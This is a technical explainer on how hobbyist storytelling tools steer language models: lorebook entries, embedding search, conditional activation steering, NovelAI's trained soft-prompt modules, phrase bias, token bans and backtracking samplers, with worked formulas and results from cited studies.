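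An entry that triggers correctly can still do harm by taking context space from the story. AI Dungeon gives the example of a player who entered a room five actions ago when the context has space for only the last two. The model then has no record that the player is in the room, however many cards describe it, and may have the player walk in again. Entries also go out of date. An entry that describes Tom as missing will be wrong after Mara finds him, until the writer changes it.

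The model can also ignore facts that do reach it or get them wrong, as AI Dungeon warned. SillyTavern attributes this to how well the model uses the extra information. Sometimes the writer causes the problem by putting a fact only in the entry's title, which neither NovelAI nor SillyTavern sends to the model. For example, an entry titled "Tom" that begins "Mara's older brother, a bad liar" never gives the model his name.

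The model can also make too much of a fact. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a small study of people who use AI companions, describes a role-play in which a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. The memory was accurate, but the character brought it up at the wrong time. One participant preferred a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating an old gesture without referring to it. A keyword rule can give the model the fact but can't specify that kind of subtle use.

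The user can find out which part failed, because AI Dungeon and NovelAI both have a viewer that displays the context. If Tom's entry is missing, the problem is the keys or the budget, and the user can fix them. If the entry is there and the model still gives Tom the wrong job, the rule inserted the text correctly but the model failed to follow it. Users can't check NovelAI's hidden entries this way, because the viewer also hides them to let authors keep secrets from players.

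### How to write an entry

Hobbyists write entries in three main formats. Tom's might look like this:

- **Prose:** Tom is Mara's older brother. He is cheerful, lies badly and owes money to Captain Voss.
- **Attribute list:** `[Tom: Mara's brother, cheerful, bad liar, owes money(Captain Voss)]`
- **Example dialogue:** "Money? What money?" Tom laughed a little too loudly and looked at the door.

SillyTavern users call the second format PList and the third Ali:Chat. kingbri recommends lists for places, objects and general descriptions, and dialogue for how a character feels about them. In kingbri's example, a list describes a slime as an enemy made of gelatin. In a separate piece of dialogue, the samurai Shizuru blushes as she remembers her first fight with one.

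This division makes sense for a model that continues text. The dialogue gives it a sample of Tom's speech to imitate, while the list fits more facts into fewer tokens. However, many bracketed lists in one context make the model more likely to put brackets in its replies. kingbri suggests enclosing all the lists in a single pair of brackets, by making "[" an always-on entry with order 2 and "]" another with order 998, so that SillyTavern sorts everything else between them. The model may also mistake prose for part of the scene, so kingbri suggests placing it well above the chat, before the character's description.

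None of these guides compares the same facts in different formats, and players' informal tests are hard to interpret. One AI Dungeon player described a character in 40 tokens of shorthand and 85 tokens of prose, but the prose mentioned his clothes twice. The same player found that the model used every detail in an entry for Mike Haggar, but Haggar is a well-known video game character, so most of those details may have been in its training data. A fair test would use an invented character, state the same facts once in each format, and count the contradictions over many outputs.

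### Searching by meaning

Retrieval-augmented generation is the general name for systems that search a collection of texts and add the relevant ones to a model's context. A lorebook is a simple case, with keywords as the search. Most such systems search by meaning instead. A separate model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

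sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

AI Dungeon now searches by both keyword and embedding. *What is the Memory System?* describes a Memory Bank that works alongside the keyword-triggered story cards. After every four actions, a model briefly summarizes an earlier group of four, and the tool stores the summary with its embedding. Once the adventure no longer fits in the context, the tool compares the stored summaries with the latest action and inserts the closest matches. For example, "Who is Sir Theo?" should retrieve a sentence in which Sir Theo introduces himself as a dragon slayer, but not "Sarah was a forest ranger." Free players can store 25 memories, and the highest-paying players can store 400. When the bank is full, the tool deletes the memories it has used least.

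This kind of search could find Tom's entry from the phrase "her brother", without anyone having to think of keys. But users cannot predict what it will find, and they have no key to correct if the wrong memory comes up. SillyTavern offers it as a replacement for the keyword check, with the budget and the other rules still in force, but advises users who want predictable results to stay with keywords.

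Similarity also works poorly on short text such as "He's back," which could match almost anything. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which built agents to play the party game Werewolf, has a model paraphrase each remark to make its intent explicit before searching. It also gives each memory a hand-set weight and a factor that shrinks with age, λ^(t−τ), where t is the current time and τ is when the memory was stored. If λ were 0.9, a memory ten steps old would count for about a third as much as a new one. The hand-set weights serve much the same purpose as a lorebook's insertion order.

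*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Drama Llama, a system in which authors write each trigger as a plain description of a situation. A language model checks whether the story has reached that situation, and if so, the system inserts a stage direction. An author could write "Mara begins to suspect her brother" without listing every way the story might express this. The author can read the condition but has to rely on the model's interpretation of it. The preliminary study involved only six authors.

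### What role-play studies have found

In *BOOKMARKS*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory for role-play. They had GPT-5.1 predict what characters would do next in stories including *A Game of Thrones* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*. Another model judged whether each prediction matched the original in emotion, intent, reasoning, stance and content. They also used 284 multiple-choice questions from *Magical Girl Witch Trials*, a Japanese mystery game which was released after GPT-5.1's training data ended.

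Their own method resembles a lorebook that the model writes for itself. Before each action, the model names up to three things it would help to know, such as "Alice's current goals". The system finds or creates an entry for each, then updates it with whatever has happened since it last used that entry. These were the results for the mystery game:

| Memory | Next-action score (%) | Correct answers out of 284 |
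|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 100 |
| Eight most similar past scenes | 39.8 | 104 |
| One running summary | 40.2 | 109 |
| Running summary in three sections | 40.8 | 112 |
| Bookmarks | 44.0 | 129 |

Searching for similar scenes added only four correct answers. Scenes that resemble the current one may not contain the clue the question depends on. The bookmarks did better, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. They helped most with actions that depended on remembered events or a character's preferences, and much less with interjections.

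Peng and colleagues did not test an ordinary keyword lorebook, so their results don't show whether one would beat similarity search. Their system did use word matching to pick examples of a character's past behaviour, using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

The study also has some bearing on entry formats. Removing the examples of past behaviour hurt predictions of emotion and intent most, while removing records of the situation, such as locations and goals, did more damage to reasoning and content. These results fit the hobbyists' habit of using dialogue for personality and lists for facts, but the evidence is indirect because the two kinds of bookmark held different information rather than the same information in two formats.

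Keeping entries current need not take much computation. The researchers estimated that rebuilding every bookmark from the start of the story would have taken 8 to 33 times as many output tokens as updating the old ones. Finding room for the entries is harder. *MemRole* (2026) gives an example from the novel *Stones from the River*, chosen for being unusually dense, in which a single turn calls on nine earlier scenes. Nine entries of 100 tokens each would fill almost half of the 1,898 tokens available to Mara's story.

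### A trigger inside the model

A lorebook rule has the form "if this appears, add that text". Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a rule of the same form inside the model, using one vector to detect a kind of prompt and another to change the response:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the vector that changes the model's behaviour, and α sets the strength of the change. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt to detect, and proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The function f equals 1 when the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. Otherwise f equals 0 and the model runs as usual.

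To make a condition vector for harmful requests, the researchers recorded a model's activations on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then extracted the main direction that separated the two groups. A search program chose the layer and the threshold, which for the model Hermes 2 Pro were layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. The other vector made the model refuse.

They then tested 450 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3 to 83.3 percent, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. About one harmful prompt in six still got an answer, either because the condition missed it or because the vector was too weak. Without the condition, the same vector made models refuse harmless requests too.

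The rules combine much as lorebook keys do. The researchers could set a model to refuse hate speech or legal questions, or reverse the comparison so that it refused everything except health questions. Topics that resemble others were harder to separate, so restricting a model to legal opinions worked less well than restricting it to hate speech, a more distinct category.

The rule appeals to writers because it uses no context tokens and can recognise a subject whatever words the story uses. But it needs access to the model's activations and a large set of example prompts, and a user cannot tell from 0.048 why a scene triggered the rule. The vector also changes a general tendency, in this case refusing, whereas a lorebook can state a particular fact, such as Tom's debt to Captain Voss, in a sentence.

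*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to a storyteller's problem: removing a concept such as "baby" or "church" only when the context evokes it. Lee and colleagues' method adds the whole vector once the condition is met. The newer method also checks each number in the activations and changes it only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted concept. With the same limits on lost fluency and knowledge, the older method cut the concept's appearances in Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, to 65 percent of their usual level, averaged over seven concepts. The extra check reduced this to 49 percent, so a writer trying to keep a concept out of a story would still see it about half as often as usual.

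## Style modules: trained soft prompts

A writer can note in a lorebook entry that Tom owes Captain Voss money, but few could explain in a sentence what makes a Victorian ghost story sound like one. In 2021 NovelAI began letting users upload a few megabytes of such stories to train a "module", a soft prompt that made the model more likely to produce similar text. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors placed in the context.

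### How prompt tuning works

Prompt tuning adds k extra vectors to those of the ordinary tokens, each with the same width d as the others, and adjusts their numbers directly. If P stands for the extra vectors and x_1, x_2 and so on for the tokens of the training text, the trainer looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | P, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

L is called the loss, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the author actually wrote. Training repeats four steps:

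1. The trainer puts the k vectors in front of a passage from the text.
2. It runs the model and computes the loss.
3. It works out how a small change to each of the k × d numbers would affect the loss.
4. It moves those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the model's own weights alone.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method for tasks with right answers, such as reading comprehension. The largest model in the paper had 11 billion parameters, and a five-vector prompt for it had 20,480. A company can therefore run one copy of a model and give every user a different prompt, which suits a subscription service.

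Prefix tuning is a closely related method. In each layer of the model, attention passes information between positions in the text. Every position has a key and a value. The model uses the keys to calculate a weight for each earlier position, then averages the values with those weights. In prefix tuning, training sets the keys and values of the extra positions separately at every layer, whereas in prompt tuning the model computes them from the extra vectors as it does for ordinary tokens.

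*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) used this method to make GPT-2 describe tables of data in prose. It trained only 0.1 percent as many parameters as fine-tuning the whole model would, and the results were about as good, and better when there was little training data.

### The hobbyists' trainers

syskn, in *mkultra*, describes a toolkit for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that trains 20 to 100 vectors. Its example, based on the novel *Neuromancer*, has 100 vectors and takes up 401 kB. That size fits prompt tuning. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of 768 numbers, so 100 of them stored as 32-bit numbers take 100 × 768 × 4 = 307,200 bytes. Writing them as text in the common base64 format adds a third, which makes 409,600 bytes, or 400 KiB. Keys and values for all 12 layers would take 24 times as much.

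Users of mkultra could insert a soft prompt anywhere in the context. The toolkit also had a "highly experimental" mode for training a soft prompt to describe a character or a setting, which lorebooks normally do.

For larger models, VE-FORBRYDERNE's *mtj-softtuner* let users train soft prompts for free on Google's servers and export them to KoboldAI. The vectors could start as a passage the user had written, as random numbers, or as tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt that starts as a passage is identical to an ordinary text prompt until training changes it. Lester and colleagues found that starting from random numbers worked worse than starting from real words in small models, but the difference disappeared in their largest model.

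The example settings in mtj-softtuner set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.00003. Lester and colleagues used 0.3. The two figures are not directly comparable because other settings also differed, but a prompt trained in such small steps may stay close to its starting text.

NovelAI's trainer made most of these choices for the user. According to NovelAI's *Modules At a Glance*, users uploaded text files, picked a model and chose how many steps to pay for. Each step covered one 256-token chunk of the text, in shuffled order. Training to 100 percent covered every chunk once, so a user who trained to 30 percent left out 70 percent of the text and could not tell which parts. The finished module worked only with the model the user had picked.

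NovelAI's *Glossary* describes modules only as "also known as Soft Prompts", which does not settle whether the company used prompt tuning or prefix tuning. Their size suggests prompt tuning. The unofficial *Glossary* for NovelAI users reports that a module takes up as much context as 20 tokens, and *OccultSage's Module Making Guide* (OccultSage, 2021) mentions "a single 200k module". NovelAI's Sigurd model was based on GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Prompt tuning would store 20 of these vectors, which take 164 kB as 16-bit numbers, or 218 kB in base64. Prefix tuning with 20 positions would need more than 9 MB, because it stores vectors for each of GPT-J's 28 layers.

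The 2021 modules therefore very probably used prompt tuning. NovelAI later listed "Modules V2" for Sigurd and Euterpe (a 13-billion-parameter model from 2022) but did not explain what had changed, so the later modules may have worked differently.

### What module makers learned

OccultSage, who had made more than 20 modules, usually aimed for 3 to 5 MB of text and about 2,000 steps, and sometimes went up to 10 MB and 3,000 steps. The guide gives these examples:

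| Module | Sources | Text (MB) | Steps | Share of text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 6 books, 6 authors | 5.8 | 2,400 | 30% |
| Xenoarchaeology | 10 books, 10 authors | 8.5 | 3,050 | 30% |
| A Counselor's Visit | OccultSage's own scenario | 1 | 1,075 | 100% |
| Cross-Genre | 14 books, 14 authors | 11.2 | 2,800 | 25% |
| THIS IS SPARTA | 5 books, 2 authors | 2.9 | 2,800 | 80% |

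OccultSage found diminishing returns after about 3,000 steps and attributed them to a limit on how much data a module could hold. That is plausible, since 3,000 steps cover 768,000 tokens and 20 of Sigurd's vectors contain only 81,920 numbers. But the guide reports no measurements, and training can also level off because the module has already learned what the passages have in common.

Users disagreed about how much of the text to cover, and much of the disagreement seems to come from people wanting different things from a module. OccultSage called full coverage "the worst possible thing" for most modules and recommended 25 to 35 percent for a general influence. Writers who wanted to be a character in the books could use 50 to 100 percent. */aids/ Module Repository*, a list of modules that users shared, includes two trained on Jane Austen's novels. Their maker recommended the one with full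 coverage for "living in the worlds of the novels" and found that the one with 30 percent kept less closely to Austen's characters and places. Another user trained to 100 percent and wondered whether that was enough. OccultSage helped make a second Roman module, with full coverage, for players who wanted to be in the empire and not just borrow its themes.

Characters from the training text could also turn up unwanted. NovelAI gave the example that if a Mr. Brown always carries a briefcase in the training text, he might appear whenever a story mentions a briefcase. OccultSage had planned a module based on a trilogy by Thomas Harlan, but dropped the idea after realising that the module would keep bringing up the protagonist, Gretchen. The Xenoarchaeology module replaced it and used one book from each of ten authors. *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines*, a guide by users who worked on NovelAI's training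 data, recommends mixing stories with different characters and locations, and deleting forewords and acknowledgements because the module will imitate those too.

Modules were much less reliable for precise facts. OccultSage wrote that facts belonged in lorebooks and that modules were for "nudging to a specific style and narrative". According to *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines*, a module trained on descriptions of Pokémon would recognise the species but mix up their types, moves and appearance. The maker of a module for the BattleTech games told users not to hope for accurate lore. SillyTavern similarly advises that soft prompts affect tone, word choice and formatting but provide no new information.

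The closest thing to a test of this is in the module repository. A user trained a module on one web author's stories, then had the model describe people and terms from them. The results were "hit or miss". Some descriptions were close, but the model failed on obscure terms, and the user suspected that accuracy depended on how often a term appeared in the stories.

### Why modules lose facts

Soft prompts can hold facts. If a writer looks up the vector for each token in the lorebook entry "Tom owes money to Captain Voss" and saves the vectors as a soft prompt, the model receives exactly the same input as it would from the entry. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) points out that every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt in this way, although most soft prompts have no equivalent text.

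Training can also store a lot of text in very few vectors. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), one trained vector made Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights frozen, reproduce up to 1,568 tokens without an error. A single vector could also store nearly 800 random tokens, so the model was not just filling in predictable prose. *Memory Tokens* (2025) similarly trains one vector on the same text until the model repeats it exactly. Each new text needs its own vector.

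Neither experiment tests whether a model can use one fact from a passage in the middle of a new scene, which is harder than reciting the passage from the beginning. But both show that 20 vectors can store a fact like Tom's debt. If a module loses that fact, the cause is more likely to be how people trained modules than a lack of capacity.

One likely cause is that the trainer never reached the fact. At 30 percent coverage, a fact that appears in one chunk has a 70 percent chance of being left out. Even a fact that appears in three chunks has about a one-in-three chance of being left out, since 0.7³ is about 0.34.

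Another possible explanation is that the loss counts every token in the training text. Learning the short sentences and ominous mood helps the module predict thousands of passages, while learning about Tom's debt helps with two or three. An adjustment that captures the style better and the debt worse therefore still lowers the total loss. On this account, modules learn whatever is frequent, which in a novel is style above all. This would also explain why they learn Gretchen and Mr. Brown's briefcase, specific details that the text repeats hundreds of times.

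None of the guides tested this explanation, but a user could have done so by training a module on many differently worded passages about Tom's debt, starting new scenes with Tom in them, and counting how often he owes money and to whom. *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines* suggests something similar, turning a short prompt into a module with 50 to 100 steps, but gives no results.

### What a prefix cannot change

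Petrov and colleagues proved a limit on prefix tuning that also applies to prompt tuning and to ordinary text prompts. Suppose a layer's attention gives the weight A_ij to token j when it processes position i, and the layer's output there is t_i. Adding one prefix vector s, which takes a share a_i of the attention, changes these to:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

t′_i = (1 − a_i) t_i + a_i W_V s

The matrix W_V, part of the frozen model, turns a vector into its value. The first equation means that the prefix reduces the attention on every other token by the same fraction. For example, if the word "she" gives 60 percent of its attention to "Mara" and 40 percent to "lamp", and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30 and 20 percent, so "Mara" still gets one and a half times as much as "lamp". The second equation means that the prefix pushes the output toward a fixed vector, W_V s, much as activation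 addition does, and the story affects only the strength of the push. A longer prefix can push in more directions, but in the researchers' tests the attention it received was split among its vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input.

They then trained small transformers on number puzzles to find out what this means for learning. These are the results of training a prefix for each new goal:

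| What the model had learned | Goal for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Counting how often each digit appears | 1% |

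Fine-tuning all the weights of the first model taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy. On the counting task, LoRA, which trains a small set of changes to the model's weights, reached 92 percent. A prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0, so a shortage of parameters does not explain its failure.

These results fit the idea that a module works as a nudge. A base model was trained on many ghost stories and, without further clues, could continue Mara's scene as a ghost story or as a comedy. A nudge in a fixed direction may be enough to select the ghost story, just as a prefix selected one of the four tasks.

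However, the proof does not explain why lorebooks are better at facts. A lorebook entry is a text prompt and has the same limit. It also leaves several possibilities open:

- **Attention in later layers can change.** The push in one layer alters the input to the next, so the next layer may distribute its attention differently.
- **A prompt can combine skills.** The model that sorted and then added 1 had never seen those two tasks together.
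- **A soft prompt placed after the text may be able to do more.** The vectors then pick up information from the story as they pass through the layers. Users of mkultra could put a soft prompt there.
- **Large models may behave differently.** Petrov and colleagues confirmed the attention pattern in the first layer of LLaMA, a full-size language model, but tested learning only on small models and left larger ones to future work.

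*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a one-layer transformer. Two training examples that share a token can require different outputs for it, and no soft prompt of any length can then produce both. The Pokémon descriptions pose a similar problem, because the word "type" needs a different continuation for each species. This is only an analogy, since real models have dozens of layers and the proof does not directly apply to them.

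*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from probability theory. It treats a trained model as a predictor that assigns probabilities to many kinds of text and narrows them as it processes its input. A prompt is evidence about which kind of text the input is. Some targets can't be reached with any prompt, only by changing the model's weights.

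*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures how accessible a behaviour is by how many trained vectors it needs. In one of the models, a 410-million-parameter Pythia, a single trained vector cut the loss on repeating one token from 19.8 to 0.16. But when the task was adapting to an unfamiliar collection of web text, 64 vectors cut the loss only from 3.00 to 2.99. That collection covered many kinds of writing, so a soft prompt for one author might achieve more. Still, the result suggests that a module may not be able to replace fine-tuning.

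On eight language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning in small models but equally well in their 11-billion-parameter model. The largest model did well even with a single vector, and using more than 20 brought little gain at any model size. Prompt tuning also did better on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia, it scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, while fine-tuning scored 54.3. The researchers suggested that this is because a frozen model is less able to memorise quirks of its training data.

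Sigurd, with 6 billion parameters, and Euterpe, with 13 billion, were near the size at which the method worked well, while the GPT-2 models that mkultra supported were far below it. But these studies used tasks with short, correct answers and did not measure whether a soft prompt could make a model write like Jane Austen.

### Reading a soft prompt

A writer can correct an error in a lorebook entry by editing it, but a module is a list of numbers and has no text to edit. Lester and colleagues tried to read their soft prompts by finding the real tokens whose vectors were closest to each trained vector. Individual vectors often made some sense. One was close to "technology", "technologies" and "technological", and prompts trained on a question set with many science questions were often close to words such as "science" and "engineering". But the prompts were not readable as sequences.

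*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that soft prompts lie in regions of the vector space separate from those of natural language, so even the nearest word can be a poor description of what a vector does. The paper also warned that someone could hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that nobody can read, which is a reason for caution with modules from strangers. OccultSage asked makers to publish the books they had used, the number of training steps and a sample of output. This at least let others judge what might be in a module and rebuild it without any book that caused trouble.

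*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, a project from April 2026, tested whether a model could describe what a soft prompt instructed it to do. An ordinary soft prompt could make the model reply in Spanish, but the model could not describe the instruction, and the prompt activated few or none of the internal features that the model uses for Spanish. When the project instead trained the soft prompt's vector in place of the symbol in the sentence frame "Please §.", the model answered correctly with "Please respond in Spanish."

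The project also trained a soft prompt to produce dramatic, literary role-play. The model described it in many ways, including "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and the style of William S. Burroughs, and sometimes named writers or characters who did not exist. No single description covered the whole effect. Such descriptions can show a writer roughly what a module does, but they require a model that answers questions about its instructions, and Sigurd would probably have continued the question as a story.

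### The end of custom modules

NovelAI no longer trains custom modules. Existing ones still work, but only on Sigurd and Euterpe, according to NovelAI's *Modules*. *Modules* calls them a legacy tool and gives no reason for the change. The unofficial *Glossary* attributes the change to better training of the models and "the selective use of LoRAs".

That explanation is plausible, given how much more LoRA could learn in Petrov and colleagues' counting test. It also fits what NovelAI offered next. For Clio and Kayra, NovelAI made its own "special modules", including Instruct, which the unofficial *Glossary* identifies as a LoRA. With Instruct, a writer can type an instruction after a curly brace, such as "{ Make the scene tense", and Mara stays in her cellar.

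## Banned tokens, phrase bias and backtracking

Notes, lorebook entries and modules change the model's input, but the model can still write a word that the user is tired of. Hobbyist tools therefore let users change the model's scores for possible next tokens just before the tool draws one. In NovelAI, users can make chosen words more or less likely with phrase bias, or rule them out with banned tokens.

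### What a bias does to a probability

Suppose a token has probability p, and the tool adds a number b to its logit. This multiplies the token's share by e^b and leaves the share of everything else at 1 − p. Dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

p′ = p · e^b / (1 − p + p · e^b)

For example, the model gives "ghost" a 20 percent chance after "Mara thought she saw a", and the user sets a bias of −2. The weight of "ghost" falls from 0.2 to 0.027 while the other tokens keep their total of 0.8, so its new probability is 0.027 / 0.827, or about 3.3 percent. The same bias has much less effect on a token that starts near 100 percent. If "ghost" had started at 99 percent, it would fall only to 93 percent.

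NovelAI warns that the effect of a given bias value "varies wildly" between models and suggests using decimals for Krake, which is especially sensitive. The formula depends on the model only through p, so the differences may come from how confident each model is or from the settings used with it, such as temperature. If the tool adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, a bias of −2 at a temperature of 0.4 has the same effect as a bias of −5 at a temperature of 1.

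Positive biases are harder to use because they apply at every position, including those where the word makes no sense. A word with a 0.1 percent chance at each position would appear in about one 150-token passage in seven. A bias of 3 raises the chance to about 2 percent, so the word would appear about three times per passage. NovelAI's "Unbias When Generated" option deals with this by removing the bias for the rest of the passage once the phrase has appeared.

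Another option, "Ensure Completion After Start", forces the rest of a phrase to follow once its first token has appeared. This can produce unwanted completions when the first token is also a common word. NovelAI's *Glossary* shows that Krake's tokenizer splits " goblin" into " go", "bl" and "in". With this option on and a bias toward " goblin", the text "She wanted to go" would presumably become "She wanted to goblin".

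Users can also attach a bias to a lorebook entry and have it apply only while the entry is active or only while it is inactive. A writer could use the second setting to discourage the name "Voss" until the captain's entry becomes active, which would make the model less likely to introduce him too early.

### Bans and how they fail

Banning a token sets its probability to zero, which is equivalent to giving it a bias of minus infinity. NovelAI accepts bans as either text or token numbers, though the numbers are specific to one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to AI Dungeon's *What are Worlds?*, people who built settings for that game could also list words to keep out of the resulting adventures.

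A stop sequence is a simpler tool that ends the passage when a chosen string appears, without changing the probabilities. The user can also set a minimum length that the passage must reach first. In a story laid out as a script, a writer who plays Mara could use "Mara:" to stop the model before it writes her lines.

Bans are most reliable when the unwanted text is a single token, such as a square bracket. Longer words are harder to ban because they may span several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning the first token also blocks every other word the model would start with it, including the word "cat" itself. Banning "atonic" only when it follows "cat" is more precise, but by then "cat" is already in the story and the model has to finish the word some other way.

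Bans can also miss variants of a word. In the *Glossary*'s example sentence, nearly every token includes the space before the word, so " fox" and "fox" are different tokens. NovelAI's bans are also case-sensitive, so a ban on "ghost" does not cover "Ghost". NovelAI warns that the model may produce an alternate spelling of a banned word. This is expected, because the story still calls for a ghost and a misspelling may be the most likely option left. Paech and colleagues cite similar findings from machine translation, where models produced slightly altered spellings and related forms of banned words.

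Even if a ban covered every spelling of "ghost", the model could still write "phantom" or "the dead woman on the stairs". The ban would satisfy a writer who is sick of the word, but not one who wants a story without the supernatural.

### Masking and conditioning

Even a perfectly specified ban has a less obvious problem. Suppose the user has banned "ghost", and the model is equally likely to write "pale" or "old" next. Without the ban, it would write "ghost" 90 percent of the time after "pale" and never after "old".

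One way to respect the ban is to generate 100 passages without enforcing it, then discard those that contain the banned word. About 50 would start with "pale", and we would discard 45 of those. That leaves 5 with "pale" and 50 with "old", so "pale" now has a probability of 5/55, or about 9 percent. This method, called conditioning on the ban, gives the model's own distribution over the passages that the user allows.

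Banning tokens as they come up, which researchers call masking, gives a different result. When the model chooses between "pale" and "old", neither word is banned, so "pale" keeps its 50 percent probability. After "pale", the model's usual next word is banned, so it has to use one of the continuations that together had only a one in ten chance. Half of all passages end up with one of these continuations, when only one in eleven should.

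Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact correction:

Q(w | text so far) ∝ P(w | text so far) · c(w)

P is the model's ordinary probability for the next token w, and c(w) is the chance that the model, writing freely after w, would produce an acceptable text. In the example, c is 0.1 for "pale" and 1 for "old". Masking in effect rounds c up to 1 whenever any acceptable continuation exists, however improbable. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) points out that this effect can be extreme. If the only permitted continuation of "pale" had a probability of 0.0001, masking would still produce it in half of all passages.

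Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model complied about 90 percent of the time. They then used masking to restrict its output to five-digit strings that either began with 1 or were 00000. The model could still comply by starting with 1, but it chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, which left 00000 as the only legal string. Only 30 percent of its answers now ended in 1.

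Conditioning is hard because c(w) depends on every possible continuation. Discarding bad passages and trying again works for short texts, but the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with length. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, a 200-token passage takes between seven and eight attempts on average, and a 1,000-token passage takes about 23,000. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records the dead ends it has reached and lowers the probability of the words that led there. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge.

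Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *The Parser Already Knows*. They let a model write 1,000 texts freely, recorded which ones were valid, and trained a small program to estimate c from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. While the model writes, the tool adds the logarithm of that estimate to each permitted token's logit. This is the same operation as a phrase bias, except that the program sets the number and can change it at every step. Averaged over their grammars, this method came four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

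One version of the program used only the candidate token and ignored the position, which amounts to a fixed list of phrase biases learned from samples. Even this could improve on masking. The tests covered database queries and logical formulas, so nobody knows how well such a list would work for a ban on ghosts. But phrase bias could also be used to discourage words that tend to lead to a banned word, in addition to banning the word itself. Hobbyist guides do not mention this use.

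### How far to go back

Another remedy is to let the model make the mistake, then delete some of the text and try again. Melcer and colleagues observe that masking and ASAp are special cases of this, since masking deletes only the offending token and ASAp starts again from the beginning. Their method, AprAD, randomly chooses a point in between, favouring recent places where the model had several plausible options.

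They compared the methods by asking Mistral-7B-Instruct to write without a particular vowel. The five tasks included describing elephants and explaining how to tie a tie, and they banned each vowel in turn.

| Method | Writing quality (1–5) | Kept to the spirit of the ban (1–3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
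| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

When it was only told to avoid a letter, the model used that letter every time. Masking kept the letter out but led to the workarounds that NovelAI warns about. With "i" banned, the model wrote "unches" for "inches", and in other outputs it dropped letters or replaced them with Cyrillic lookalikes. AprAD usually found real words instead. One of ASAp's guides to tying a tie contained only the words "To create". ASAp scored badly because the researchers stopped each attempt after 2,000 runs of the model.

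The differences are large, but they come from a small test. Four AI researchers each rated 25 of the 100 outputs without knowing which method had produced them, so each output had only one rater. Banning a vowel is also a much harsher restriction than most writers would want, since nearly every sentence would break it.

### Backtracking over phrases

Hobbyist tools adopted a form of backtracking for a different reason. Their users were tired of stock phrases, which they called "slop". Banning each word in a phrase such as "shivers down your spine" would also remove words that a writer needs elsewhere. ExLlamaV2, a program for running models on home computers, let users list strings to ban. Its example gives the model the opening "You can lead a horse to water" and bans "make it drink". Paech and colleagues credit this feature as similar to their own.

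KoboldCpp, another program for running models at home, added "Anti-Slop Sampling" in October 2024, a year before the *Antislop* paper. Users could ban up to 48 phrases, and the next version raised that limit considerably. The feature ignored capitalization. Text appeared on the screen slightly late because the program held back enough words to delete the longest banned phrase before the user saw it.

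Users then shared ban lists. Sukino, who published one for these programs, warned that it would "break the model" in tools that could ban only individual tokens. In those tools, each entry on the list would add to the "catatonic" problem.

The sampler in *Antislop* works as follows:

1. The model writes as usual, and the tool stores each token along with the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. After each token, the tool checks whether the text now contains a banned word, phrase or pattern.
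3. If it does, the tool goes back to the phrase's first token and lowers that token's probability to p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It removes unlikely candidates with a filter called min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Then it draws again.
5. If the same token comes up anyway, the tool lets the phrase stand and ignores it from then on, so that it cannot get stuck in a loop.

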